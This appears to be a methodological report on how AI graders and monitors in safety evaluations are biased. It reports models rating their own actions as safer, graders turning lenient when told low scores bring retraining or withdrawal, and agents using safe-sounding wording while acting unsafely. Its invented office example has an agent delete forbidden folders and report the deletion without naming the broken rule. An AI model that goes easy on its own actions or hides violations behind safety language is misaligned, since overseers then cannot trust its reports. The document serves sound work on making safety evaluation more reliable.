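Ulurmak and Kurban see a conflict of interest when a model grades safety-filtered versions of itself or of a closely related model. This can distort each version's unsafe rate without biasing the comparison between them. If both versions come from the same model and the intervention doesn't change its style, the grader is equally lenient towards both, and the extra leniency largely cancels out.

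Suppose the grader in the chatbot example normally marks as unsafe 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones. For responses that resemble its own writing, these rates fall to 80% and 3%. The true unsafe rates are still 20% for control and 15% for treated.

| Responses that resemble the grader's own | Control, observed | Treated, observed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arm | 22% | 17.75% | 4.25 points |
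| Both arms | 18.4% | 14.55% | 3.85 points |
| Control only | 18.4% | 17.75% | 0.65 points |
| Treated only | 22% | 14.55% | 7.45 points |

When both arms resemble the grader's writing, the measured effect is slightly smaller than when neither does. The case in the third row could occur when a model grades itself and the safety principles make its responses more formal or more repetitive. The grader is then lenient only towards the untreated arm, so most of a real benefit disappears from the measurement. The case in the fourth row could occur when a developer trains a model on safe responses written by the grader, because the training can make the model both safer and more similar to the grader in style.

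Comparisons between different models are open to this bias even if nobody changes the models' style. A company's grader that scores its own model and a competitor's corresponds to the third or fourth row. When a company's newest model grades itself and its predecessor, some of the family preference may cancel. The medical results imply that a grader's bias towards itself differs from its bias towards a sibling by only about 0.2 positions, but most of those siblings were close contemporaries, and an older model may write less like its successor.

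An evaluator with access to the grader's token probabilities can check for this risk before grading. If one arm's responses are much more predictable to the grader than the other's, familiarity could affect the comparison. Such a gap is a reason to repeat the grading with a model from another family, but it doesn't prove bias, since an intervention can make responses both clearer and more predictable.

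## What graders are told about authorship, consequences and expected results

The wording or layout of a grading request can indicate that the grader wrote the response, that a bad score will have serious consequences, or that someone has already judged the work a failure. Unlike a model's habits of style, these cues come from the evaluator, so researchers can measure their effect by changing the request and keeping the response the same.

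### When the grader has just taken the action

Developers often ask a coding agent whether a patch (a change to a program) is correct or safe in the same conversation where the agent wrote it. A chat model receives the conversation as a series of turns marked as the user's or the assistant's. The patch appears in an assistant turn, so the label identifies the model as the author.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions in three layouts. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's turn in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared as the assistant's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. Self-attribution bias is the extra leniency in the second and third layouts compared with the baseline.

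The clearest results come from patches that tests had shown to be correct or incorrect. GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own patches from 0 to 10. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5 therefore went from misranking about one pair in 100 to misranking eight or 11. The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of incorrect patches more than its ratings of correct ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

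The bias also affected judgments of risk. Khullar and colleagues planted comments encouraging insecure code in software projects, and kept only the patches that followed those comments. In one test, self-attribution made a grader five times as likely to approve such a patch. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the same leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An earlier version of the research, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after an experimenter had made them click it.

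### Why tests on fixed examples miss the problem

Developers often test a grader on a stored set of actions by people or other models. This can miss self-attribution bias, which is usually strongest when a model rates its own output. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the two layouts that presented the patches as Claude's. If a developer used this result to set a cut-off for blocking bad patches, the cut-off might fail once the model started rating its own work.

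That example changes the grader as well as the author, but Khullar and colleagues found the same pattern across many pairs of models. The layout is therefore unlikely to be simply a more lenient way of asking, since that would raise the ratings of every model's patches. Authorship alone doesn't explain the bias either. According to the team's LessWrong post, *Self Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, models rated their own patches much like other models' patches when the request didn't indicate who had written them.

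Tests on fixed examples can even suggest a bias in the opposite direction. When the ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven were harsher on essays that appeared to be their own, by 0.15 points (GPT-5 mini) to 2.42 points (Gemma 3 27B). But the layout also lowered some models' risk ratings for fixed computer-use scenarios, so tests on fixed examples sometimes do detect the leniency.

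### Why stating the author had less effect

Khullar and colleagues also left insecure patches in the user's turn and changed only the stated author. A grader's average scores usually differed by no more than 0.5 points on the ten-point scale, whether the request attributed the patch to the grader, another model or nobody. By contrast, in the label-swap experiment by Chae and colleagues, calling a selection the grader's own raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

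The two results are similar in size relative to their scales. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and 0.5 is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues called the effect of stated authorship weak because the layout had a much larger effect. Their result is compatible with average label effects as small as those Popov found.

The task may explain some of the remaining difference, because a security flaw is more definite than originality and gives a grader something specific to find. However, labels can also have no visible effect on tasks that require judgement. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that authors' prestige affected neither the scores two models gave scientific manuscripts nor how often the models detected errors. One model's average score was 7.43 with the authors hidden and 7.44 with prestigious authors.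 The labels described human researchers, so the study didn't test how graders respond when told the work is their own.

The wording of the baseline request seems less important, since Khullar and colleagues tried several versions and saw only minor changes. The best-supported explanation for the large effect is that the grader had just produced the action, because the experiment varied this directly. That explanation can't account for the smaller effect Chae and colleagues found, because their graders saw each selection in a new request and responded equally to true and false authorship labels. Graders therefore seem to respond a little to a statement of authorship and much more to work that appears in their own turn.

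### Telling graders what will follow from a verdict

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether graders change their verdicts when told the consequences for the model under test. Before any grading began, they collected 1,520 responses, some of them clearly safe answers or refusals and others subtly or openly harmful. Three graders (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) marked every response safe or unsafe under four sets of standing instructions.

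The first set mentioned no consequences. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. The question, the response and the required verdict format stayed the same.

Gupta and colleagues compared unsafe rates with and without the notices in 72 combinations of grader, benchmark, type of response and stated consequence. They report that the rate fell or stayed the same in 58. Their detailed results give 56, which are very unevenly divided between the two safety benchmarks:

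| Benchmark | Unsafe rate fell | Unchanged | Unsafe rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

The HarmBench results consistently show leniency. On WildGuard, 10 of the 16 falls came from DeepSeek-V3, and the other two graders became stricter more often than they became more lenient.

The largest fall was for subtly harmful HarmBench responses, where the deployment notice reduced the share that DeepSeek-R1 marked unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. For subtly harmful WildGuard responses, the same notice raised the share it marked unsafe by 2.4 points. In the detailed results, the average fall across both benchmarks was between 0.3 and 2.6 points for each pairing of grader and consequence, but Gupta and colleagues' summary gives 2.2 to 3.5.

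Leniency also reduced false alarms. Without a notice, Qwen marked 10% of the clearly safe HarmBench answers unsafe, and each notice lowered this to 7.3%. On a third benchmark, which consists of ordinary questions, the notices made Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 more likely to mark refusals unsafe.

Using the same responses throughout rules out differences in the material. Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment notice to make graders stricter, because a mistake could expose millions of people to an unsafe model. One explanation for the leniency is that graders tend to avoid giving the model a low score that would prevent its deployment. Another is that any notice headed "important context" changes the verdicts. A placebo notice, such as an irrelevant sentence of similar length, could have distinguished between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

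Some of the shifts may be chance. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an identical comparison of two models changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. That was a different task with two closely matched models, but if a fifth of the verdicts on 150 responses changed at random, the unsafe rate would typically move by 3 or 4 points. Gupta and colleagues tested the five largest shifts and found all of them statistically significant, but choosing the largest shifts overstates their significance. The 72 combinations also reuse the same responses and baselines, which weakens the overall test of direction (P < 0.001).

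A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that graders rarely mention the author labels that influence them. However, the search terms included words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear in some discussions of harmful requests for other reasons. Since the search found none of these words in 4,560 judgments, it may not have worked properly.

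### Telling graders what result to expect

A previous score can influence a grader even when the score is meaningless. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some requests described the text as a revision and gave a random previous score below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points, and the share of texts it scored 4 or above fell by 22 percentage points. The numerical experiment tested only low previous scores, so it can't show whether a high one would raise ratings.

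Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested the effect of graders' expectations in both directions. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as reorganising files or fixing software. These graders could check the facts by running code, querying databases and inspecting the agents' work. Separate automated checks or reference verdicts established the right answer.

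Each grader first judged a task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then had the grader judge it three more times with an added note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows how often the note reversed a correct verdict.

| Tasks | Correct passes reversed by a failure note | Correct fails reversed by a success note |
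|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 21% | 36% |

Notes suggesting failure misled graders more than notes suggesting success on four of the five datasets. The exception was SWE-bench. Brown and colleagues suggest that it may differ because the graders had seen the benchmark in training, or because the agents' records already contained passing tests that were hard to dismiss. SWE-bench also supplied most of the tasks. Across all five datasets, two of the four graders were slightly more susceptible to success notes, but all four were more susceptible to failure notes when SWE-bench was excluded.

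The graders often found the right evidence and then ignored it. In one case, a grader confirmed that an agent had correctly transferred all 200 customer records but still marked the work as failed, deferring to the expert. A panel of three models attributed at least two thirds of the two Claude graders' harmful reversals to this kind of deference. These graders also made more harmful reversals when they investigated for longer, although difficult tasks may have caused both the longer investigations and the reversals.

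In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify which of several possible errors an agent had made. Assertions that the agent had made an error influenced the grader much more than requests to check for one, and "definitely" had more influence than "possibly". A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. The extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the bias, a possibility that the stated-consequences experiment couldn't rule out.

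Even a note from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought it might be incomplete, or a similarly tentative note in the other direction, reversed an average of 11% of correct verdicts. The expert's note reversed 31%. Some of these reversals probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, though taking the majority of three reduces that variation.

A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful reversals, in which the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore argue against simply teaching graders to ignore prior information. Their argument is weaker when graders are comparing arms, because a note that one arm should be safer states in advance the result that the comparison is meant to test.

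### Whether the bias flatters or penalises an intervention

If the evaluator in the chatbot study tells the grader that the treated arm should be safer, the grader may report false failures in the control arm and excuse real ones in the treated arm. Both errors make the intervention look more effective than it is. A grader might instead expect more failures from the treated arm if told that developers added the principles after an incident, which would bias the result against the intervention.

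In the table below, the expectation reverses 5% of the correct verdicts that conflict with it, less than half the average effect of the tentative note in the agent experiment. The true unsafe rates (20% and 15%) and the grader's error rates without a cue are the same as before.

| What the grader expects | Control, observed | Treated, observed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 22% | 17.75% | 4.25 points |
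| Treated responses will be safer | 25.8% | 17.1% | 8.7 points |
| Treated responses will be less safe | 21.1% | 21.8% | −0.7 points |
| Failures in both arms | 25.8% | 21.8% | 4.0 points |

When graders expect results that favour the intervention, the measured effect roughly doubles, and when they expect the opposite, a helpful intervention looks slightly harmful. Expecting failure in both arms raises both unsafe rates by about 4 points but changes the comparison between them very little.

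As in the earlier examples, most of the distortion comes from false alarms on safe responses, so describing the control arm as risky distorts the result more here than describing the treated arm as safe. The difference would be larger if safety graders were swayed more by suggestions of failure than by suggestions of success, as the agent graders were on four of the five datasets. Nobody appears to have tested this for safety verdicts, and the SWE-bench results show the pattern can reverse.

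Stated consequences can also bias a comparison in either direction if they apply to only one arm, such as a new model awaiting release. On HarmBench, the retraining notice lowered the share of responses Qwen marked unsafe by 6.0 points for subtly harmful responses and 2.7 points for safe ones. If the evaluator gave this notice only for the treated arm, and that arm's unsafe responses were all subtly harmful, its measured unsafe rate would fall by about 3.2 points, making the intervention look better than it is. The same grader's WildGuard results imply a rise of about 0.6 points, which would make it look worse.

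Self-attribution bias, a model's leniency toward its own actions, makes a new model look safer than it should compared with its predecessor if the new model rates its own actions in the same conversation while a separate grader rates the predecessor's. If each chatbot rates itself, the leniency may largely cancel out, but the treated and control chatbots then have different graders. The treated chatbot still has the safety principles in its instructions when it rates its actions, and they may make it stricter. It could then report more unsafe actions than the control chatbot even if it took fewer.

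## How safety vocabulary and style affect safety scores

A safety intervention can change a model's vocabulary as well as its behaviour. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example is an office assistant, and its safety principles include respecting human oversight and weighing the interests of all stakeholders. A user asks it to email a confidential customer list to a private address, which is against company rules. Both versions of the chatbot send the list. The control version reports, "I've sent the customer list to that address." The treated version reports, "Having weighed the interests of all stakeholders, and with full respect for human oversight, I've sent the customer list to that address."

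The two responses are equally unsafe because the same data leaked in both cases. The treated chatbot also repeats phrases from its principles. These phrases are framework vocabulary, which means words from a safety method, constitution or policy that appear in the treated model's answers and reveal which study arm the answers came from.

In practice, too, models can sound safe while acting unsafely. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that, under alignment constraints, invoked ethical principles and expressed concern for everyone's wellbeing but could still suppress dissent and violate boundaries. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examined three model architectures and found that the internal variables that strongly controlled a model's safety judgements only weakly controlled which action it preferred.

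*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) tested 24 models, which overestimated their own altruism by an average of 12 percentage points. How strongly a model associated altruism with positive concepts did not significantly predict its choices (r = 0.22), but the sample was small enough that a moderate relationship is still possible (95% interval about −0.20 to 0.57).

### Two ways the words can change a score

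If a grader has been told that one chatbot received the principles, framework vocabulary in a response can reveal which chatbot wrote it, even when the evaluator hides the label. The grader's expectations may then bias the verdict just as they would if the label were visible.

Safety vocabulary can also raise a response's score directly, even if the grader knows nothing about the experiment. An evaluator who bases the rubric on the same principles as the treatment may include a criterion for respecting human oversight. The grader could then give the treated response a better score because it contains a claim to respect oversight.

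*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives an example of a grader crediting safety language. Researchers asked two models, in Telugu, how to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model listed the steps and added a short section on ethical considerations. The AI grader accepted the answer and cited the ethics section as its reason. The example can't show that this section changed the verdict, because it doesn't include a grade for the same answer without it.

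Graders may also favour text that repeats their reference material. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) built an automated search for unknown grader biases and ran it on seven fairly small open models. Among other biases, it found a preference for answers that exactly match the source or reference text, even when other answers are as good. The search treats any rise in the grader's error rate as confirming a bias, which is a low bar.

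In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), memorised stock phrases had at most very small effects on the scores an AI-based system gave to short written responses. The system did not grade safety, and its rubric may have had little in common with the phrases.

Safety words can also count against a response. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, found that graders could label a question about illegal stock-trading methods as toxic because it contained the word "illegal". Graders could make the same mistake when a chatbot names the harm it is avoiding.

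### Adding an apology to an unsafe answer

Experiments with apologies provide the most direct evidence on safety wording. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 graders from five model families which of two answers was safer, or whether they were tied. The 2,303 pairs of answers covered misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material.

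The researchers then added features that should not affect safety, which they call artifacts. For example, when the request was for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, the apology artifact put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before the answer but kept all the tweets. Other artifacts added a false source, reworded the answer at greater length, added a closing offer of help, or swapped the order of the two answers.

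In the first test, each grader compared an answer with a copy of itself that contained the artifact. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treated a tie as the correct verdict and measured:

net preference = share of verdicts for the copy with the artifact − share for the original

A grader that always called a tie would score zero, and so would one that chose each version equally often. The second test, which was closer to an ordinary evaluation, compared answers from two different models. The researchers added the artifact to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

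| Grader | Net preference for the apology, same answer | Change in win rate, two models | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 points | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 points | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 12 points | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 points | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 points | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 12 points | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | 4 points | 70% |
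| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | 5 points | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 point | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 point | 62% |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points | 62% |

The top figure, which the study's text gives as 98%, applies to answers that are otherwise equal, where even a slight preference can decide the verdict, as with the votes on blog posts. Answers from different models usually differ in other ways, so an apology decides fewer of those verdicts. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found a similar pattern for other grader biases, which had more influence on alignment data than on factual questions, and suggested that the quality gaps were smaller in the alignment data.

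A 15-point shift is still large. If two equally safe models each won half of their comparisons, adding the apology to one model's answers would raise its share of wins to 65%. Repeating identical requests changed win rates by less than one point, so variation between runs can't explain the shift.

The other changes to the text had much less effect. Longer wording and the offer of help moved win rates by at most 2 points, and the false source lowered them by up to 8. The graders therefore don't reward added text in general. They seem to respond to the apology because models commonly apologise when they refuse unsafe requests.

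The apology is an imperfect stand-in for framework vocabulary because the added sentence also says that the chatbot cannot respond, so a grader may mistake the whole answer for a refusal. Phrases such as "the interests of all stakeholders" don't sound like a refusal, so their effect could be smaller.

### Larger graders and juries

Larger graders were not consistently harder to mislead. When the two answers came from different models, the larger Llama, Claude, Mistral and Command graders were less sensitive to the apology than the smaller versions, but GPT-4o was slightly more sensitive than GPT-4o mini. The larger grader was more sensitive to answer order in three of the five families. Swapping the order changed win rates by 18 points with Llama 3 70B and by 4 points with Llama 3 8B.

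A grader's agreement with people was also a poor guide to how much an apology would affect its verdicts. Command R Plus, made by the researchers' employer, Cohere, tied for the lowest agreement with human verdicts but was almost unaffected by the apology. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more often and was the most affected. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how this can happen by describing a hypothetical dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A grader that only detected apologies would match most of the human labels, so testing on that dataset couldn't show whether a grader was assessing safety or just detecting apologies.

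The researchers also tried juries, in which several graders vote and the majority decides. The most robust jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose the last two partly because one tended to favour the first answer and the other the second, so these preferences could cancel out. This jury was much less sensitive to artifacts than a typical individual grader, and its 70% agreement with people was close to the best individual result.

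The jury remained sensitive to answer order and apologies. Voting can cancel opposite biases, but nine of the 11 graders, including two of the three jurors, favoured the answer with an apology when the answers were otherwise identical. The researchers also picked the jurors using results from the same tests, so the jury might do worse on new data.

### Retelling the same answer as a story

Style can change verdicts even without any safety words. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. Human annotators who had not seen the original labels gave the rewritten answers the same labels at least 99% of the time for each style.

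Four AI graders built for safety classification were less consistent. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. The story style made three of them miss more harmful answers, and the HarmBench grader's miss rate rose by 24 percentage points.

The last column of the table applies these error rates to an intervention that only makes a chatbot's responses read like stories, assuming that 20% of responses are truly unsafe in both arms.

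| Grader | Harmful answers missed, original and story | Safe answers marked harmful, original and story | Apparent reduction in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12%, 36% | 22%, 14% | 11.2 points |
| ShieldGemma | 50%, 70% | 10%, 4% | 8.8 points |
| WildGuard | 2%, 12% | 12%, 6% | 6.8 points |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4%, 2% | 12%, 18% | −5.2 points |

Scores from three of the four graders would show a benefit where none exists, and scores from the fourth would show harm. For HarmBench, more than half of the false benefit comes from fewer false alarms on safe answers, even though missed harms rise by three times as many percentage points as false alarms fall.

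Each cell in the two middle columns covers only 50 answers, so one answer changes a score by 2 points. HarmBench's 24-point increase is a net change of 12 answers, but LLaMA Guard's apparent strictness comes from three more false alarms and one fewer miss, which could easily be chance. All four graders are also much older and smaller than current frontier models.

### Graders' own idea of safety

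A clearer definition in the rubric may not stop graders from rewarding safe-sounding words. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 graders, including three specialised safety models, to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Removing the standard definition entirely changed accuracy by no more than 0.02.

They then changed the definition of what was safe. One version counted all information about self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the graders changed an average of 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%.

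The graders could follow unfamiliar instructions unrelated to safety. Most of them correctly applied a rule that any mention of a ball sport was unsafe. They also adapted better to the altered definitions when asked to answer "A" or "B" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", changing more than twice as many verdicts. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the graders understood the definitions but mostly relied on the idea of safety they had learned in training.

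*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* seems to contradict this, but it tested a different kind of change. When it replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, graders changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The lenient policy covered the same risks and only raised the threshold for a violation, and the researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous cases. Alloula and colleagues changed which topics counted as unsafe, which contradicted what the graders had learned. Graders may adjust readily to a new threshold but not to a new definition of what is dangerous.

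Graders can also react to changes that don't alter meaning. In the policy study, moving a policy's exceptions into a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical requests, although three annotators had confirmed that the meaning was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale grader, showed no change beyond that variation, so stronger graders may be less sensitive to a rubric's wording.

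*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides more evidence that some graders keep the same verdict when the rubric changes. In about 1,000 tests each, a Gemma grader changed its verdict as desired 17% of the time and a Llama grader 32%. Nearly all the remaining verdicts stayed at "violate".

These results suggest that rewriting the rubric in plain language may not be enough to remove the effect of framework vocabulary on scores. It would reduce any credit for matching the rubric's words, but a grader could still reward words it associates with safe answers. Asking for "A" or "B" might help, though Alloula and colleagues didn't test whether it makes graders less sensitive to the wording of responses.

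### Crossing the action with the wording

No published experiment seems to test directly how framework vocabulary affects alignment scores, but the nearest studies each cover part of the question. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared refusals that gave an ethical reason with refusals that gave a technical one, such as a lack of current data. AI graders rated the ethical refusals, but not the technical ones, more favourably than human users did. These ratings weren't safety scores, though, and the study didn't cover unsafe actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) kept web agents' actions fixed and found that changing only the style of their written reasoning could raise false passes by 5 to 10 points, but its graders judged whether the agents had completed their tasks rather than whether they had acted safely.

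A decisive experiment would cross the action with the wording. For each of many tasks, the evaluator would prepare four versions of the response:

| | Neutral wording | Framework wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe action** | Sends the list and reports it plainly | Sends the list and mentions stakeholders and oversight |
| **Safe action** | Declines and reports it plainly | Declines and mentions stakeholders and oversight |

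The neutral versions should contain filler of about the same length, such as "Having checked the file and confirmed the address", so that the experiment doesn't also measure the effect of a longer response. People who don't know the purpose of the study should confirm that the wording leaves the action and the useful information unchanged. The grader should then score each version several times, in separate requests, to measure how much its scores ordinarily vary.

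The two rows measure different errors. Among unsafe actions, a lower unsafe rate with framework wording means that the words hide failures. Among safe actions, a lower rate means that they prevent false alarms. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Share marked unsafe | Neutral wording | Framework wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 90% | 78% |
| Safe action | 5% | 4% |

If 20% of responses were truly unsafe in both arms and every treated response used safety vocabulary, the grader would mark 22% of control responses and 18.8% of treated responses unsafe. An intervention that changed only the chatbot's words would therefore appear to reduce unsafe responses by 3.2 percentage points. If only half of the treated responses used the vocabulary, and safe and unsafe responses were equally likely to use it, the apparent reduction would be 1.6 points. If an intervention really lowered the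 unsafe rate from 20% to 15%, using the vocabulary in every treated response would raise the measured reduction from 4.25 points to 6.9.

The row for safe actions needs far more responses than the row for unsafe actions. Suppose framework wording changes 15% of the verdicts on unsafe actions from unsafe to safe and 5% the other way. About 150 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that net shift of 10 points. If it changes 2% of the verdicts on safe actions from unsafe to safe and 1% the other way, the same chance of detecting the 1-point shift would require about 2,300 pairs. An evaluator who tested only a few hundred safe responses could miss a shift this small, which matters because most responses in a real evaluation are safe.

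The four versions alone can't show why the words change a score, so the evaluator can repeat the grading with different instructions. If the effect shrinks when the evaluator rewrites the rubric in plain language with the same meaning, the words raised scores by matching the rubric. If the effect changes when the grader learns that one chatbot received the principles, it depends partly on the grader recognizing which chatbot wrote the response. A third wording, with phrases from an unrelated safety policy, would show whether any safe-sounding language has the same effect.

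The experiment could also test whether rubrics about specific actions reduce the bias, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest. Some recent evaluations already use such rubrics. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only actions the agent carried out, checks them with a program where possible, and hides the agent's private reasoning and the condition labels from the grader. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), the grader reports whether the model took each of five actions, and the researchers derive the harm label from those reports. That grader still reads the model's reasoning, so virtuous language could influence its reports.

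Agreement with human reviewers wouldn't be enough to show that such rubrics work. *BARC-Bench* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to look for specific unsafe actions, and this grader agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 agent runs. But the reviewers saw the grader's verdicts when making their own, which may have raised the agreement. The check also did not vary the agents' wording. Another approach is to remove framework vocabulary from the responses before grading.

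### When wording is part of the outcome

A grader is right to consider wording when the words themselves help or harm someone. For example, a reply to a person in crisis can do damage through its tone even if its advice is correct. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) assesses the psychological safety of conversations on defined dimensions, including crisis assessment and the safety of advice, rather than with a single overall verdict, which might reward a safe-sounding style over noticing that someone is in danger.

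*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used an AI grader to classify 3,200 responses and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. Someone who asked an innocent question may reasonably resent that. Pasch found that AI graders rate ethical refusals more favorably than people do, so framework vocabulary could make a refusal worse for the user while improving its score.

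The objection fails when the words make no difference to anyone affected. Mentioning stakeholders doesn't help the customers whose data leaked, and adding an ethics section doesn't make the deepfake instructions any less usable. If the chatbot had written, "I've sent the list, but this breaks the company's rules, so you should report it now," the warning could have limited the damage. It would deserve credit for that, and the same credit in any other words that gave the same information.

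An evaluator who cares about both action and wording can score them separately and write the criteria for each before grading begins. In the office example, the leak would then count as a failure in both arms, and any credit for the treated chatbot's manner would go into the wording score.

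## How to mask an alignment evaluation

A masked grader should receive all the information it needs to judge a response without learning which study arm the response came from. These aims can conflict when the system under test is an agent, because its records mix evidence of what it did with traces of the software that ran it, which can reveal the arm.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a model's measured safety depends on its scaffold, the software that directs the model through several steps. Six models answered up to 2,617 test items in four arms, one without a scaffold and one for each of three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason and call tools in a loop, a second scaffold has a critic review the first answer, and map-reduce splits a question into parts and combines the results. Map-reduce lowered the overall safety rate by 7.3 percentage points, while the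 other two scaffolds changed it by less than one.

In the study's first version, from February 2026, Gringras described a masking protocol with five steps:

1. Strip identifying text from the responses.
2. Give each response a random identifier and seal the key that links identifiers to arms.
3. Have the graders score the responses.
4. Test whether the graders can guess the arm.
5. Lock the scores and unmask.

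Agent evaluations need some further steps, as an invented example can show. The office assistant from the earlier examples now has access to a shared drive, and a user asks it to free up space. Company rules forbid deleting any folder labelled "retain". The treated agent lists the folders, deletes one with that label and reports, "In keeping with my commitment to human oversight, I've freed 40 GB by removing old finance files." The run is unsafe, but the message doesn't mention the broken rule.

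### List what could reveal the arm

The evaluator first opens several complete grading requests from each arm and notes every difference. For the treated agent's run, the list might look like this:

| Part of the record | What it could reveal | What the masked grader receives |
|---|---|---|
| File name containing "principles" | The arm | A random identifier |
| Standing instructions | The arm, because they include the safety principles | The company's file rules only |
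| Private reasoning that names the model | The model | Nothing |
| Log entry "principles check: passed" | The arm | Nothing |
| Running time and number of steps | The arm, because the check adds a step | Nothing |
| Folder list and delete command | Little or nothing | Both, unchanged |
| Final message | The arm, through its vocabulary | "I've freed 40 GB by removing old finance files." |

This takes a few hours of reading. Evaluators who inspect only the responses, and not the whole request, can easily miss cues in the instructions to the grader.

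Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, found such a cue in their own grading prompt. Nine models described animations of moving triangles, and three AI graders scored how much intention each description attributed to the shapes. The graders didn't know which model had written a description, but the prompt gave them an expected score range based on human averages, such as 4 to 5 for clips in which one triangle manipulates another.

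After an audit, Zhang and colleagues removed the expected scores and had the same graders score the same descriptions again. The average for those clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31 on a scale from 0 to 5. The models still scored well below typical adults (4.3), so the main conclusion didn't change, because the expected scores had pulled the models' results towards the human average. In a safety evaluation, a prompt that gave different expected scores for the two arms could create a measured effect.

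### Let a program score what it can

A program can compare the drive before and after the run and record a violation if a "retain" folder is missing. No name or phrase can influence that result. Gringras used programs to score 80.7% of the 60,112 observations by extracting multiple-choice answers. The other 19.3% (11,622 observations) came from a test of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and needed an AI grader.

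Masking therefore matters most for the refusal test, where ReAct lowered the score by 5.2 points and map-reduce raised it by 6.7. The grades on that test were also the least certain. When GPT-5.2 rescored a sample from each test, its agreement with the original scores (kappa) was 0.49 on the refusal test and between 0.78 and 0.95 on the others.

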